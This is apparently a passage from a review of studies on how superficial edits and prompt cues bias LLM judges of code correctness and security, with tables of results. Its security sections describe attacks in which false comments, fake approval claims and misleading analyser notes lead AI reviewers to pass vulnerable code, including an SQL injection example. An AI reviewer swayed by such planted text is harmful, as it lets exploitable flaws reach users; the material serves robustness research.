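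The beginner comments lowered acceptance more consistently, in 57 of 60 comparisons. All three exceptions involved Llama 3.1 70B. The average change was 5.6 points, but CodeLlama 34B changed much more. It normally accepted 88% of the correct Python programs and 79% of the wrong ones. With a beginner comment it accepted 46% and 44%, so its verdicts barely depended on whether the program was correct.

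The researchers call these two effects "authority" and "reverse authority" bias, but every comment that says a beginner wrote the code also warns that the code may be faulty. A judge could be responding to the warning and ignoring the author's experience. The study didn't test a comment that says only "written by a beginner", which would be needed to separate the two effects.

### False descriptions of the task

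False descriptions had the largest negative effect. They changed accuracy by 15.3 points on average and made "incorrect" verdicts more likely in 59 of the 60 comparisons. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 86.5% to 59.8% for correct Java programs and from 36.7% to 21.5% for wrong ones.

A shift in the threshold explains most of this change but not all of it. GPT-4o's d′, which measures how well it separates correct programs from wrong ones, fell from 1.44 to 1.04 for Java when the descriptions were added, and by between 0.16 and 0.36 in the other four languages. The claim of correctness barely changed GPT-4o's d′ in Python, so the false descriptions appear to weaken its ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones in a way that the claim does not. A user could not fully correct for this by adjusting how much confidence to require.

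Moon and colleagues suggest that judges anchor on the description inside the code, comparing the program with the behavior described in the comments instead of with the task. In their example, a group of people has to travel through six cities by five means of transport, each with a limited capacity, and the program must print the shortest total time. The judge accepted a correct solution but rejected it after o4-mini's comments were added. One reason it gave was that the program ignored the ship's capacity, which echoes one of the comments.

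One of the comments in this example reads "Incorrectly assumes ship departures don't affect the final time calculation". A judge that believed this accusation of error would reject the program without being confused about the task. The researchers had asked o4-mini for comments that were wrong about the code's behaviour, and they do not report how many of the results were accusations like this one. The 15.3-point average therefore mixes the effects of misdescriptions and accusations, and the published figures don't show how much of it is anchoring.

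The judge also objected that the same program subtracts 1 from a number and then adds 5 when it should add 4, although the two are equivalent. It made this false complaint both when the program had a beginner comment and when it had an unused function, and neither edit affects the arithmetic. It looks as though each edit made the judge more likely to find fault, and the judge then picked the same fault each time. This is only one program, which the researchers chose as an illustration, but it is a reason not to treat a judge's explanation as an account of what changed its verdict.

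### Larger judges

Moon and colleagues did not find that larger models resisted these edits better, and on false descriptions the larger models looked worse. The average change in accuracy was 20.8 points for GPT-4o compared with 16.1 for GPT-4o-mini, and 19.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B compared with 11.7 for the 8B version.

Some of that difference comes from measuring the effect in percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 12% of the correct Python programs to begin with, so its acceptance rate could fall by at most 12 points, and it fell by 10. GPT-4o's rate fell by 24 points from 85%, a much smaller proportion. The criterion, which locates the judge's threshold, gives a fairer comparison because it is less affected by such limits. In Python, the false descriptions moved it by 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini, and by 0.58 for the larger Llama and 0.79 for the smaller. By this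 measure, model size made no consistent difference.

The CodeLlama results have the same problem. The average change over the six edits was about 19 points for the 34B model and 4 for the 7B model. But the 7B model accepted 95% of correct programs and 89% of wrong ones before any edit, so it had little room to become more lenient, and its smaller change does not show that it is robust.

No published study appears to have repeated the six edits on models released in 2026. *Bias in the Loop* comes closest, but it studies cues in the judge's prompt more broadly. The 2026 CodeJudgeBench results suggest that the problem persists, but the effects measured on GPT-4o and its contemporaries may differ in size on current models.

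### Random names

Replacing the variable names with random letters made judges more likely to output "correct" in 80% of comparisons, with an average change of 4.3 points. This needs explaining, because a human reader would probably trust the renamed program less.

Moon and colleagues tested the effect of name length with Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Python programs, using random names of 1, 2, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 48 letters. One-letter names made the judge slightly stricter than it was with the original names. Names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. Since all of these names are equally meaningless, the trend must come from their length or something correlated with it. Moon and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the judge takes long names as a sign of abstraction or sophistication.

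Another possibility is that long random names make bugs harder to find. A judge that accepts programs when it finds no fault in them would then accept more wrong ones. The results for GPT-4o fit this explanation better. Averaged over the five languages, its acceptance of correct programs hardly changed (down 0.3 points), while its acceptance of wrong programs rose by 4.5 points. If long names simply looked impressive, both should have risen. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, d′ fell in every language, by 0.05 to 0.27. Each drop is small enough to be noise, but chance alone is unlikely to produce ten drops out of ten.

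In a second example from the study, the two kinds of edit led to different errors. The task was to find how many power strips are needed to get a certain number of sockets, and the program wrongly printed 0 in some cases where the answer was 1. The judge identified this fault in the unedited version. When the comment "correct code" was added, the judge still wrote in its explanation that the output should logically be 1, but it approved the program anyway. When the program had random names, the judge missed the fault and gave 0 as the right output.

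#### How much models rely on names

Other experiments have measured how names affect models in tasks other than judging correctness. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, gave models a function and a one-sentence description and asked whether the two matched. They replaced the function's names with neutral placeholders such as `var0` or with names taken from an unrelated function. With borrowed names, the running total in our example might become `word_count` and the list `sentences`. In a second test, the model had to choose between the correct description and that of the function that had supplied the names. The models date from 2024.

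| Model and test | Original names | Neutral placeholders | Another function's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, accepts the right description | 76.5% | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, picks the right one of two | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, accepts the right description | 87.9% | 75.1% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, picks the right one of two | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, accepts the right description | 81.0% | 70.7% | 47.4% |
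| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, picks the right one of two | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |

With neutral placeholders, the models rejected more of the correct descriptions, but they still picked the correct one almost every time when they had to choose. They could still recognise what the function did but had become more reluctant to say "yes". Misleading names had a worse effect, leading the models to choose the description that fitted the names over the one that fitted the code about a quarter of the time. This is direct evidence that the meaning of names can lead a model to misread code. It is stronger than any evidence in the study of judges because the researchers could check that the errors went in the predicted direction.

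How much names influence a model depends on how hard the question is to answer from the code alone. Shen and colleagues also asked models for the type of a variable (a number, a list and so on) in 317 cases where nearby code determined the type. Removing the variable's name or giving it a misleading one changed accuracy by at most 3.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. This suggests that a misleading name would affect a judge less when a bug is visible in a single line than when finding it requires following values through the whole program, but nobody seems to have tested that.

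These results seem to conflict with those of Moon and colleagues, since losing meaningful names made models say "yes" less often in one study and more often in the other. The kind of code may explain the difference. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, found that variable names had a median length of about two characters in one collection of contest solutions, compared with eight in a collection of ordinary classes. When they removed the names, the scores for GPT-4o's summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 on a 100-point scale for the ordinary classes, but only from 73.4 to 70.1 for the contest solutions. Contest programmers use names like `n` and `a`, which mean little, so replacing them with random 24-letter names removes very little information and adds a lot of text. Ordinary software would lose more meaning, and the net effect on a judge could well be different.

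Le and colleagues also had models predict what programs would print, much as a judge does when it traces a program by hand. On the contest solutions, GPT-4o got 82.9% right with the original names and 75.5% with placeholders. Names that wrongly described the program barely lowered its score (82.3%). All four models did worst with names made of characters that look alike, such as rows of the digit 1, which brought GPT-4o down to 68.7%. This supports the idea that awkward names make a program harder to trace, whatever they mean.

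Names may also help a model recognise a program from its training data. When the researchers changed the inputs so that the correct output changed too, Llama 4 Maverick still gave the old output for nine of the contest solutions with their original names, five with look-alike names and three with misleading names. CodeNet has been public since 2021, so the judges may have been trained on some of Moon and colleagues' programs, and renaming could remove any advantage this gave them.

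Moon and colleagues publish accuracies but no flip rates, so the share of verdicts that their edits reversed is unknown. It could be much larger than the net changes in accuracy. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) reports both measures for two small models that wrote assertions, which are formal statements of how a chip design should behave. Neutral names lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by only 1.0 point, yet 10.2% of its correct answers became wrong. The accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite rose by 9.8 points, but 19.5% of its correct answers became wrong. Adding redundant brackets made more correct answers wrong than renaming did, 21.8% for Qwen and 27.0% for DeepSeek.

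### Unused functions and length

Moon and colleagues report that adding one unused function changed the judges' accuracy by 3.1 points on average, in no clear direction. They suggest that the extra length makes the program look more thorough, while the unused function raises doubts about whether the program is coherent or complete, and that these two influences cancel out.

A simpler explanation, at least in part, seems to be that each judge shifted in a fairly clear direction and pooling the results hid this. Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient in nine of its ten comparisons, and GPT-4o became stricter in nine of ten. Shen and colleagues saw a similar split between models when they inserted a short block of dead code (code that has no effect) as a control in their matching test. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell by 14 points, while the other three models lost less than one point.

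Adding more unused functions did shift the verdicts in a consistent direction. The researchers added as many as eight to the Python programs and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the results.

| Unused functions | Average length of correct programs, in characters | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 327 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 558 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 579 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
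| 4 | 981 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 1,463 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 1,938 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Acceptance of wrong programs rose from 36.5% to about 53%, with most of the increase occurring by the fourth function. Acceptance dipped between one function and two, a step that added only about 20 characters to the average correct program. This fits the idea that length matters more than the number of functions.

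With unused functions added, Gemini became more willing to say "correct" but separated correct from wrong programs about as well as before. Its d′ was 1.18 with no unused functions and 1.16 with eight, with no trend in between. These figures don't support the explanation that the judge overlooks the bug because the original program makes up only about a sixth of the text once there are eight unused functions. Unused functions seem to act on this judge much as the comment "correct code" acts on GPT-4o.

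Researchers have long known that judges of ordinary text tend to favour longer answers, and Moon and colleagues see their result as another case of this. A judge might treat length as a sign of effort, which is often reasonable for an essay. But the added functions are working solutions to other problems, so they add competent code as well as length. Adding functions with obvious bugs would help show which of the two matters. It is also unclear whether the result extends beyond Gemini, which had already leaned toward "correct" after a single added function. GPT-4o had leaned the other way, and nobody has reported its verdicts with eight.

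### Rewriting the program itself

Comments, names and unused functions leave the working parts of a program as they were. In the experiment on 332 correct functions described earlier, Crupi and colleagues mostly changed the working parts. They had six edits to choose from, which they tried in this order:

1. turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or the reverse
2. swap the two branches of an `if` statement and adjust the condition
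3. swap two statements that don't depend on each other
4. reverse the meaning of a true-or-false variable wherever it appears
5. rename a variable to `var`
6. insert a statement that has no effect

Each function received one edit, usually the first applicable one on the list. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected 46% of the edited Java functions and 54% of the edited Python functions, while GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% and 36%, respectively.

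The difference between the languages is hard to interpret because the two sets of functions received different edits. A quarter of the Java functions had a loop rewritten, compared with 3% of the Python functions. The most common edit to the Python functions was swapping statements. The researchers did not report results for each edit separately, so the figures don't show whether rewriting a loop changes a judge's verdicts more than renaming a variable does.

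GPT-4-turbo's verdicts were not arbitrary, though. It reacted much more strongly to the planted bugs, rejecting 97% of the Python functions that contained one.

#### Chains of edits

Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, applied up to five edits in a row. In their benchmark, CETBench, a model gets two Python programs and must decide whether they always produce the same output. A judge that compares a candidate with a reference solution has a similar task, although equivalence is not the same as correctness.

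CETBench uses seven kinds of edit, most of them similar to those of Crupi and colleagues. Each has a harmless form and a form that breaks the program. For example, reversing an `if` condition and swapping its branches doesn't change what the program does, but reversing the condition alone introduces a bug. The researchers ran the contest's tests on every edited program. They kept a harmless edit only if all the tests still passed, and a breaking edit only if at least one failed.

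The clearest results come from pairs that began as two copies of the same program. Before the edits, every model recognised at least 99% of these pairs as equivalent. The table shows the share of correct answers after the edits.

| Model | Harmless edits: answers "equivalent" | Breaking edits: answers "not equivalent" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 98.0% | 30.5% |
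| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.5% | 93.0% |

DeepSeek-Coder called almost every pair of programs equivalent, including solutions to entirely different problems. It would therefore do very well on a test of invariance alone, but it failed to detect a single broken program. The largest drops in CETBench reflect this kind of failure, in which small models overlook real bugs in programs that look alike. These drops are not evidence that harmless edits confuse the models. Noise doesn't explain them either, because the small models usually gave the same answer all five times they were asked a question.

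GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, is the newest model in any of these experiments, and it had the opposite weakness. It wrongly classified nearly one in ten of the harmlessly edited pairs as different. It did even worse on correct solutions to the same problem by different programmers, recognising only about 54% of these pairs as equivalent before any edits, compared with 73% for GPT-4o. This tendency also inflates its score on broken programs, because a model that answers "not equivalent" whenever two programs look different will be right about many broken pairs without finding the bug. When the researchers read models' step-by-step explanations for such pairs, they found many that reached the right answer by citing a harmless difference between the two algorithms and missed the planted error.

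GPT-4o's detection rate also depended on the kind of bug. It was good at spotting variables renamed in one place but not another, which often leaves an undefined name. Excluding those edits lowered the share of broken copies it detected from 81.0% to 75.5%. With all the edits included, asking it to reason step by step lowered the share from 81.0% to 65.5%.

Giving a judge a reference solution might therefore introduce a new bias. A judge that behaves like GPT-5.1 in this test could reject a correct program because it solves the problem differently from the reference. Moon and colleagues gave their judges no reference solution, so their results don't show whether one would reduce or increase the effects of comments, names and unused code.

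## Misleading comments in security review

In security review, a judge has to say whether code contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. This function contains one of the best-known kinds:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    # The query is parameterized
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

The comment is false because the function pastes the user's text into a database command. Someone who types part of a command instead of a name can make the database run it, which is called SQL injection. A parameterized query would prevent this by sending the name separately from the command.

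To grade correctness, a judge has to compare the whole program with the task and consider every possible input. In security review, it only has to recognise a known kind of flaw, and the line that reveals the flaw looks the same with or without a false comment. False comments might therefore influence security reviewers less than they influenced the judges of contest programs, which accepted more wrong solutions when a comment called them correct. But some vulnerabilities are much harder to see, such as those that depend on the order in which two processes act or on how long a comparison takes, and a judge has to find them by reasoning about the code.

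### False comments in 100 vulnerable programs

In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) found that misleading comments had almost no effect. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability, and prepared up to eight versions of each, differing only in their comments.

| Comments | Programs |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
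| Accurate, with a warning about the flaw | 100 |
| Neutral descriptions | 100 |
| Misleading, such as calling an unsafe query parameterized | 100 |
| Adversarial, such as claiming that someone has already approved the code | 100 |
| Invented records of a formal security review | 30 |
| Long, accurate comments on harmless code, with a brief dismissal of the flaw | 30 |
| Technical arguments that cite real standards | 30 |

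Eight models reviewed the programs in 9,366 primary evaluations. The five commercial models received all eight kinds of comment, and the three open models received only the uncommented and adversarial versions. Thornton asked the models to list vulnerabilities and counted a flaw as found if the response contained any keyword from a list for that flaw.

| Model | Found without comments | Found with adversarial comments | Newly missed | Newly found |
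|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

Detection fell by at most about 4 points and rose by at most 5, and none of the changes was statistically significant. (Thornton gives the range as −5 to +4 because the figures are changes in the share of flaws missed.) With comments, the five commercial models together missed 14 flaws they had found without them and found 13 they had missed, out of 473 comparisons. Comments are therefore unlikely to change these models' detection rates by more than two or three points on average.

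The other comments also made little difference. Merely misleading comments lowered detection for all five commercial models, but only by 1 to 4 points. Accurate comments that warned about the flaw raised detection by at most 3 points.

### What the null result covers

The results for single models are less conclusive than the total. If an adversarial comment had made Claude Opus 4.6 miss five more flaws and find no new ones, the p-value would have been 0.063, which is not significant. Llama 3.3 changed its verdict on 23 programs, and with that many changes, a net loss would have had to reach 11 points to be significant.

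The open models each changed between 22 and 29 verdicts, even though their detection rates barely moved. Thornton ran each combination only once, with some randomness in the models' output, so the changes could be noise. Alternatively, the comments could have made some flaws harder to notice and others easier.

Keyword scoring may also have hidden some of the effect. Some adversarial comments name the flaw they deny is there. If a model believed such a comment and repeated it, Thornton's keyword scoring would count the flaw as found. Thornton argues that scoring errors cancel out because the same keywords apply to both versions, but this error is much more likely when there is a comment to repeat. Thornton checked 14 responses to the three elaborate kinds of comment and found this error in one. With so few responses, the true rate could be as high as 21%.

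Every program in the test was vulnerable, so the results can't show whether the comments changed how well the models distinguish safe code from vulnerable code.

Thornton used an easier set of programs to test the elaborate comments than to test the simple ones. The elaborate comments appeared only in the first 30 programs, which included no Java. Without any comments, the commercial models found 98.0% of the flaws in those 30 programs, compared with 90.5% in the other 70. Detection stayed above 95% with the elaborate comments, but that result covers only flaws that the models almost always found when there were no comments.

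However, three of the five commercial models missed the flaw in one of the harder programs when it carried the adversarial comment. The flaw lay in how several steps of a Java authorization process fit together, so no single line revealed it. Real projects probably contain more flaws like this than Thornton's programs do, since most of those were 15 to 60 lines long and ordinary analysis tools could detect all of their flaws.

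### Cues outside the code

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) changed the text around the code and got a very different result. They gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions from real projects, and the repaired version of each, and asked whether each function was vulnerable. They also used 2,212 vulnerable functions in Java and Python. The models had to answer yes or no without writing out any reasoning first, and explain their answer in at most ten words.

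Each prompt contained a reassuring or an alarming cue. Each gap in the table is the percentage of vulnerable C and C++ functions that the models flagged with the alarming cue, minus the percentage they flagged with the reassuring one. The averages are calculated from each model's published results.

| Reassuring version | Alarming version | Average gap | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior security engineer wrote the code | A new junior developer wrote it | 11.4 | −4.4 to 23.5 |
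| The author has a long record of efficient code | The author is new and had inefficient code rejected | 15.2 | −0.4 to 45.9 |
| Recognising safe code prevents delays | Missing vulnerable code causes serious damage | 25.2 | 13.6 to 36.3 |
| Verify that the code follows security guidelines | Identify potential violations of the guidelines | 19.6 | 5.6 to 30.4 |
| An automated analysis marked the code safe | The analysis marked it vulnerable | 14.6 | −9.4 to 40.9 |
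| The code passed its security checks | It did not pass | 11.9 | −0.5 to 21.6 |

Across the three languages, 133 of the 144 gaps were statistically significant. All eight models responded in the expected direction to the framing of the task or its consequences, but their responses to the other cues varied. GPT-5.2 detected vulnerabilities about 9 percentage points less often when the prompt described the code as already marked vulnerable. Changing the stated author between a security engineer and a junior developer changed 27 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts on vulnerable functions, 12 in one direction and 15 in the other, so the net effect was small.

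The cues mainly shifted the models' threshold for flagging code. When a cue led a model to flag more vulnerable functions, the model also flagged more repaired ones, by about the same number. Across all models and cues, each one-point rise in the detection rate came with a 0.994-point rise in the false-alarm rate. Shahriar and colleagues also examined nine vulnerable functions that GPT-5.2 flagged only when they were attributed to a security engineer. Its explanations named the real flaw in two cases and were clearly wrong in five.

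These models could barely distinguish the vulnerable functions from the repaired ones. With a neutral prompt, GPT-5.2 flagged 90.1% of the vulnerable functions and 86.0% of the repaired ones. That is a d′ of about 0.2, compared with 1.36 for GPT-4o on Moon and colleagues' contest programs. When a judge is this close to guessing, almost any cue that changes its verdicts will change them equally for both groups. The cues didn't make these models better at finding flaws, but the results don't establish whether the same cues would harm a more capable reviewer.

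Some of these cues are not clearly superficial. A reviewer that is unsure about a function has some reason to consider an earlier verdict. It can also reasonably be more lenient if the person running the review says that false alarms are a serious problem. But these cues become a risk when the programmer whose code is under review can write them. Shahriar and colleagues show that this is a realistic concern, because some review tools include the programmer's description of a change in the prompt along with the code.

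The cues about the author changed detection by an average of 17.0 points for flaws that take reasoning to find, such as a possible division by zero, and by 8.6 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice. Explicit earlier verdicts also had a larger effect on the first kind (19.7 points, compared with 12.6 for the second). The statements about consequences affected both kinds about equally.

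### False reports from analysis tools

Many review systems give the model notes from a static analyser, a program that examines source code without running it. The analyser might report that the code checks an index before using it, or that the check is missing. Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when such notes are wrong in *Trusting the Tool*. They built their own analyser so they would know which notes were true, and used 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions.

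One study added comments to some vulnerable functions falsely stating that the missing check was present, and to some repaired functions falsely stating that the newly added check was missing. It compared the models' verdicts with those they gave when the comments on the same operations were true. The study covers eleven model configurations from four companies and 16,572 reviews.

Accurate comments raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Comments that falsely said the code was safe had a larger, harmful effect. For example, deepseek-chat found 75% of 83 vulnerable functions with accurate comments and 64% with false ones. In a follow-up on seven models that Liu and Gao had not tested, false comments significantly lowered detection for four, by 13 to 19 points.

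False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any model. Deepseek-chat even did better with them, correctly clearing 79% of the repaired functions, compared with 67% with true notes. The false alarms seem to have directed the model to the relevant part of the code, where it found the check.

To compare the two effects, Liu and Gao calculated an asymmetry:

A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

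The first bracket uses vulnerable functions and the second uses repaired ones. A is zero if a model follows false assurances and false alarms equally, and positive if it follows assurances more. Before running the seven new models, Liu and Gao wrote down their prediction that A would be positive. A averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances moved the verdicts about 11 points toward "safe", while false alarms moved them about 6 points away from "vulnerable".

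This pattern suggests that the models check false alarms and false assurances differently. If only their threshold for flagging code had shifted, they would follow both kinds of note to a similar degree. In its written answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the claims in the false alarms and 76% of those in the false assurances. This means it could usually identify a false assurance when asked to check, but often didn't check one during the review.

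The 11-point fall for deepseek-chat probably overstates the harm compared with giving the model no notes. True notes about a vulnerable function point toward its flaw, and they seem to have raised detection by about 6 points, although that gain was not significant. The effect also varied between samples. On 300 new pairs, deepseek-chat fell by only 6 points, which was not significant, while Alibaba's qwen-plus, which had shown no effect before, fell by 11.

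### Misleading text when a model traces a program

Other researchers have asked models to predict a program's output, which has one definite answer that the model can work out from the code. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,279 such questions, using programs with misleading comments, misleading print statements or plausible but wrong hints about the result. It also tested versions with altered structure and names. Most of the models dated from 2024.

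When the models answered directly, misleading comments lowered their accuracy by an average of 13.5 points, and wrong hints lowered it by 11.1. Reasoning step by step helped. On human-written programs, misleading comments reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 64.5% to 45.7% when it answered directly, but only from 94.4% to 87.5% when it reasoned first. Telling it to ignore the comments raised its accuracy on direct answers only to 45.9%.

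Three models trained to reason at length before answering did even better, with one exception. At its high reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3-mini answered every question about the human-written programs correctly without misleading text. Misleading comments lowered its score by 5.6 points, and wrong hints lowered it by 28.4. At the low setting, comments lowered its score by 12.3 points and hints by 19.6. The extra reasoning seems to have protected o3-mini from vague false comments but not from a specific wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one point to the same hints.

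*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models with the same kinds of change. The table shows how much misleading text lowered each model's accuracy, as a percentage of its original score.

| Model | Original accuracy | Misleading comments | Wrong hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 99.5% | 0.0% | −0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 100.0% | −0.5% | −1.9% |
| o4-mini, with reasoning | 99.0% | −13.6% | −6.8% |
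| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 97.6% | −27.6% | −8.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, direct answer | 85.6% | −7.9% | −3.9% |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 73.1% | −21.1% | −21.1% |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer | 78.8% | −30.5% | −20.7% |

The reasoning models were usually more robust, but misleading comments reduced Qwen3-235B's performance more than GPT-4o's. These questions were very easy for the strongest models, so the results don't show how misleading text would affect those models on problems that are hard for them.

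### Why the results differ

Three models appear in both studies, so newer models alone can't explain why Thornton found a much smaller effect than Shahriar and colleagues did. The next table shows how many percentage points each model's detection rate differed from its rate without a cue. The figures from Shahriar and colleagues are for C and C++.

| Model | Thornton: adversarial comment | Shahriar and colleagues: code marked safe | Shahriar and colleagues: benefit of recognising safe code |
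|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −1.1 | +0.3 | −21.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | −3.2 | −18.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.0 | −23.9 | −41.6 |

For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the type of cue seems to explain much of the conflict between the results. A claim that the code had already passed a review had little effect on either model, whether it appeared in a comment or in the prompt. Both models became far more lenient when the prompt mentioned the benefits of recognising safe code, a cue that Thornton did not test.

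Llama 3.3 ignored claims of approval in one study and followed them in the other. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the difference. Thornton put the claim in the submitted code and asked for a list of flaws. Shahriar and colleagues put it in the instructions, asked for an immediate yes or no, and used flaws that were harder to find. Nobody seems to have changed these conditions one at a time.

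Thornton suggests that security reviewers resist false comments because they can verify the answer in the code. Thornton contrasts this with an experiment in which hidden instructions strongly biased LLM reviews of scientific papers, where quality is more a matter of opinion. But models can also verify what a program outputs or whether it contains a check, and misleading text still caused errors in both cases, so being able to verify a claim helps only if the model does it. The model may recognise an obvious SQL injection before the comment has any influence, but the comment has more chance to affect the verdict when the flaw is subtle.

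Shahriar and colleagues' results for different kinds of flaw support this explanation, but Thornton's results for open models are evidence against it. Those models missed between 28% and 47% of the flaws when the code had no comments, so many of the programs must have been hard for them. Adversarial comments still didn't lower their detection rates overall.

Thornton also used the same fixed comments for every model. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tested seven models on malicious scripts. The effect of comments claiming the code was safe varied by model, and heavy use of them often raised suspicion. Liu and Gao describe research in which misleading text submitted alongside a code change worked much better when attackers refined it than when they used blunt templates. The same may be true of comments, so a determined attacker might achieve larger effects than the small ones Thornton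 found.

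## Candidate order, labels and other cues in the judge's prompt

A prompt that asks a judge to compare two candidates also contains cues outside the code, like those that swayed the security reviewers. One candidate has to come first, and the prompt may name the model that wrote each candidate or describe how it worked. Researchers test the effect of these cues by changing only the presentation and keeping the code identical.

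### Which candidate comes first

Position bias is a tendency to favour a candidate because of its place in the prompt. In the earlier example, function A is correct and function B is faulty because it counts zeros. A judge that always picks the function that comes first is right in one of the two orders. If the correct candidate comes first in half of all pairs, this judge scores 50%, the same as guessing at random. If a pair counts as correct only when the judge picks the correct candidate in both orders, this judge scores zero and random guessing scores 25%.

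Random errors also lower the stricter score. If a judge has no position bias but errs at random in 20% of its calls, it gets 80% of single comparisons right and only 64% of pairs right in both orders. Random errors therefore account for part of the drop between the two scores, such as the 8% to 24% drop that *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports for general-purpose models.

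The largest test of order effects in judging code is CodeJudgeBench, a 2025 preprint by Jiang and colleagues. It uses 5,352 pairs of one good and one bad candidate, based on programming contest problems. The candidates are solutions to a problem in 2,103 pairs and attempts to repair a faulty program in 2,409. In the other 840 pairs, they are unit tests for the same problem, and the judge has to pick the one with the correct expected output. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the candidates.

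The 26 judges date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, at 82.1% averaged over the three tasks, and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 79.9%. Most models that don't reason at length before answering scored below 60%. Many judges did worse than guessing on the hard pairs, partly because the benchmark defines a pair as hard when strong judges tend to get it wrong.

Moving the correct candidate from one position to the other changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1 32B, a model trained for judging, favoured the second candidate in all three tasks. Qwen3-32B favoured the first candidate when it judged solutions and the second when it judged repairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the least position bias.

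Order effects may become apparent only when a judge has to make several comparisons in a row. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B were about equally accurate on ordinary pairs of solutions (72.9% and 72.4%). Jiang and colleagues then required each judge to prefer a correct solution to every wrong one for the same problem, while alternating the solutions' positions. On solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, AceReason succeeded 29.9% of the time and Qwen3-14B 37.2%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to AceReason's position bias.

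#### Newer judges

The effect of candidate order varies widely among newer models. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared judges on summaries of ordinary text. Swapping the order changed Claude Haiku 4.5's preferred summary in 908 cases. In 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its preference in 142 cases and showed almost no overall preference for either position.

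The same model can favour different positions on different tasks. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary in that test, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where it compared answers to 29 questions, the first answer won most of the repeated trials on 21 of them. A correction measured on one task could therefore make judgments worse on another.

Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, found little order effect when a judge compared whole sessions of coding agents. The judge scored the advantage of the second agent over the first. Write s(A, B) for the score with A first and s(B, A) for the score with B first. Then

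difference between agents = [s(A, B) − s(B, A)] / 2

effect of order = [s(A, B) + s(B, A)] / 2

A judge that ignores order gives opposite scores when the two candidates are swapped, so the order effect, which is the average of the two scores, is zero. When Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were compared on their end results, the scores were −0.39 in one order and 0.35 in the other. The difference between the agents, averaged over both orders, was therefore −0.37, and the order effect was −0.02. Across two pairs of agents and five criteria, the order effect never exceeded 0.04 in size.

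This judge's prompt included a separate written review of each agent and an instruction to rely mainly on those reviews, an advantage most judges lack. The scores are also averages over many tasks, so the test would not detect a judge that favours the first agent on some tasks and the second on others.

Scoring each candidate alone avoids the problem of candidate order but often produces ties. When Jiang and colleagues had ten judges mark solutions from 1 to 5, the judges gave the correct and the wrong solution the same mark in 37% to 60% of pairs. The order of the score descriptions in the rubric can also affect the marks. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shuffled these descriptions and found that judges favoured certain positions in the list, which varied by model.

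### Notes that describe the candidates

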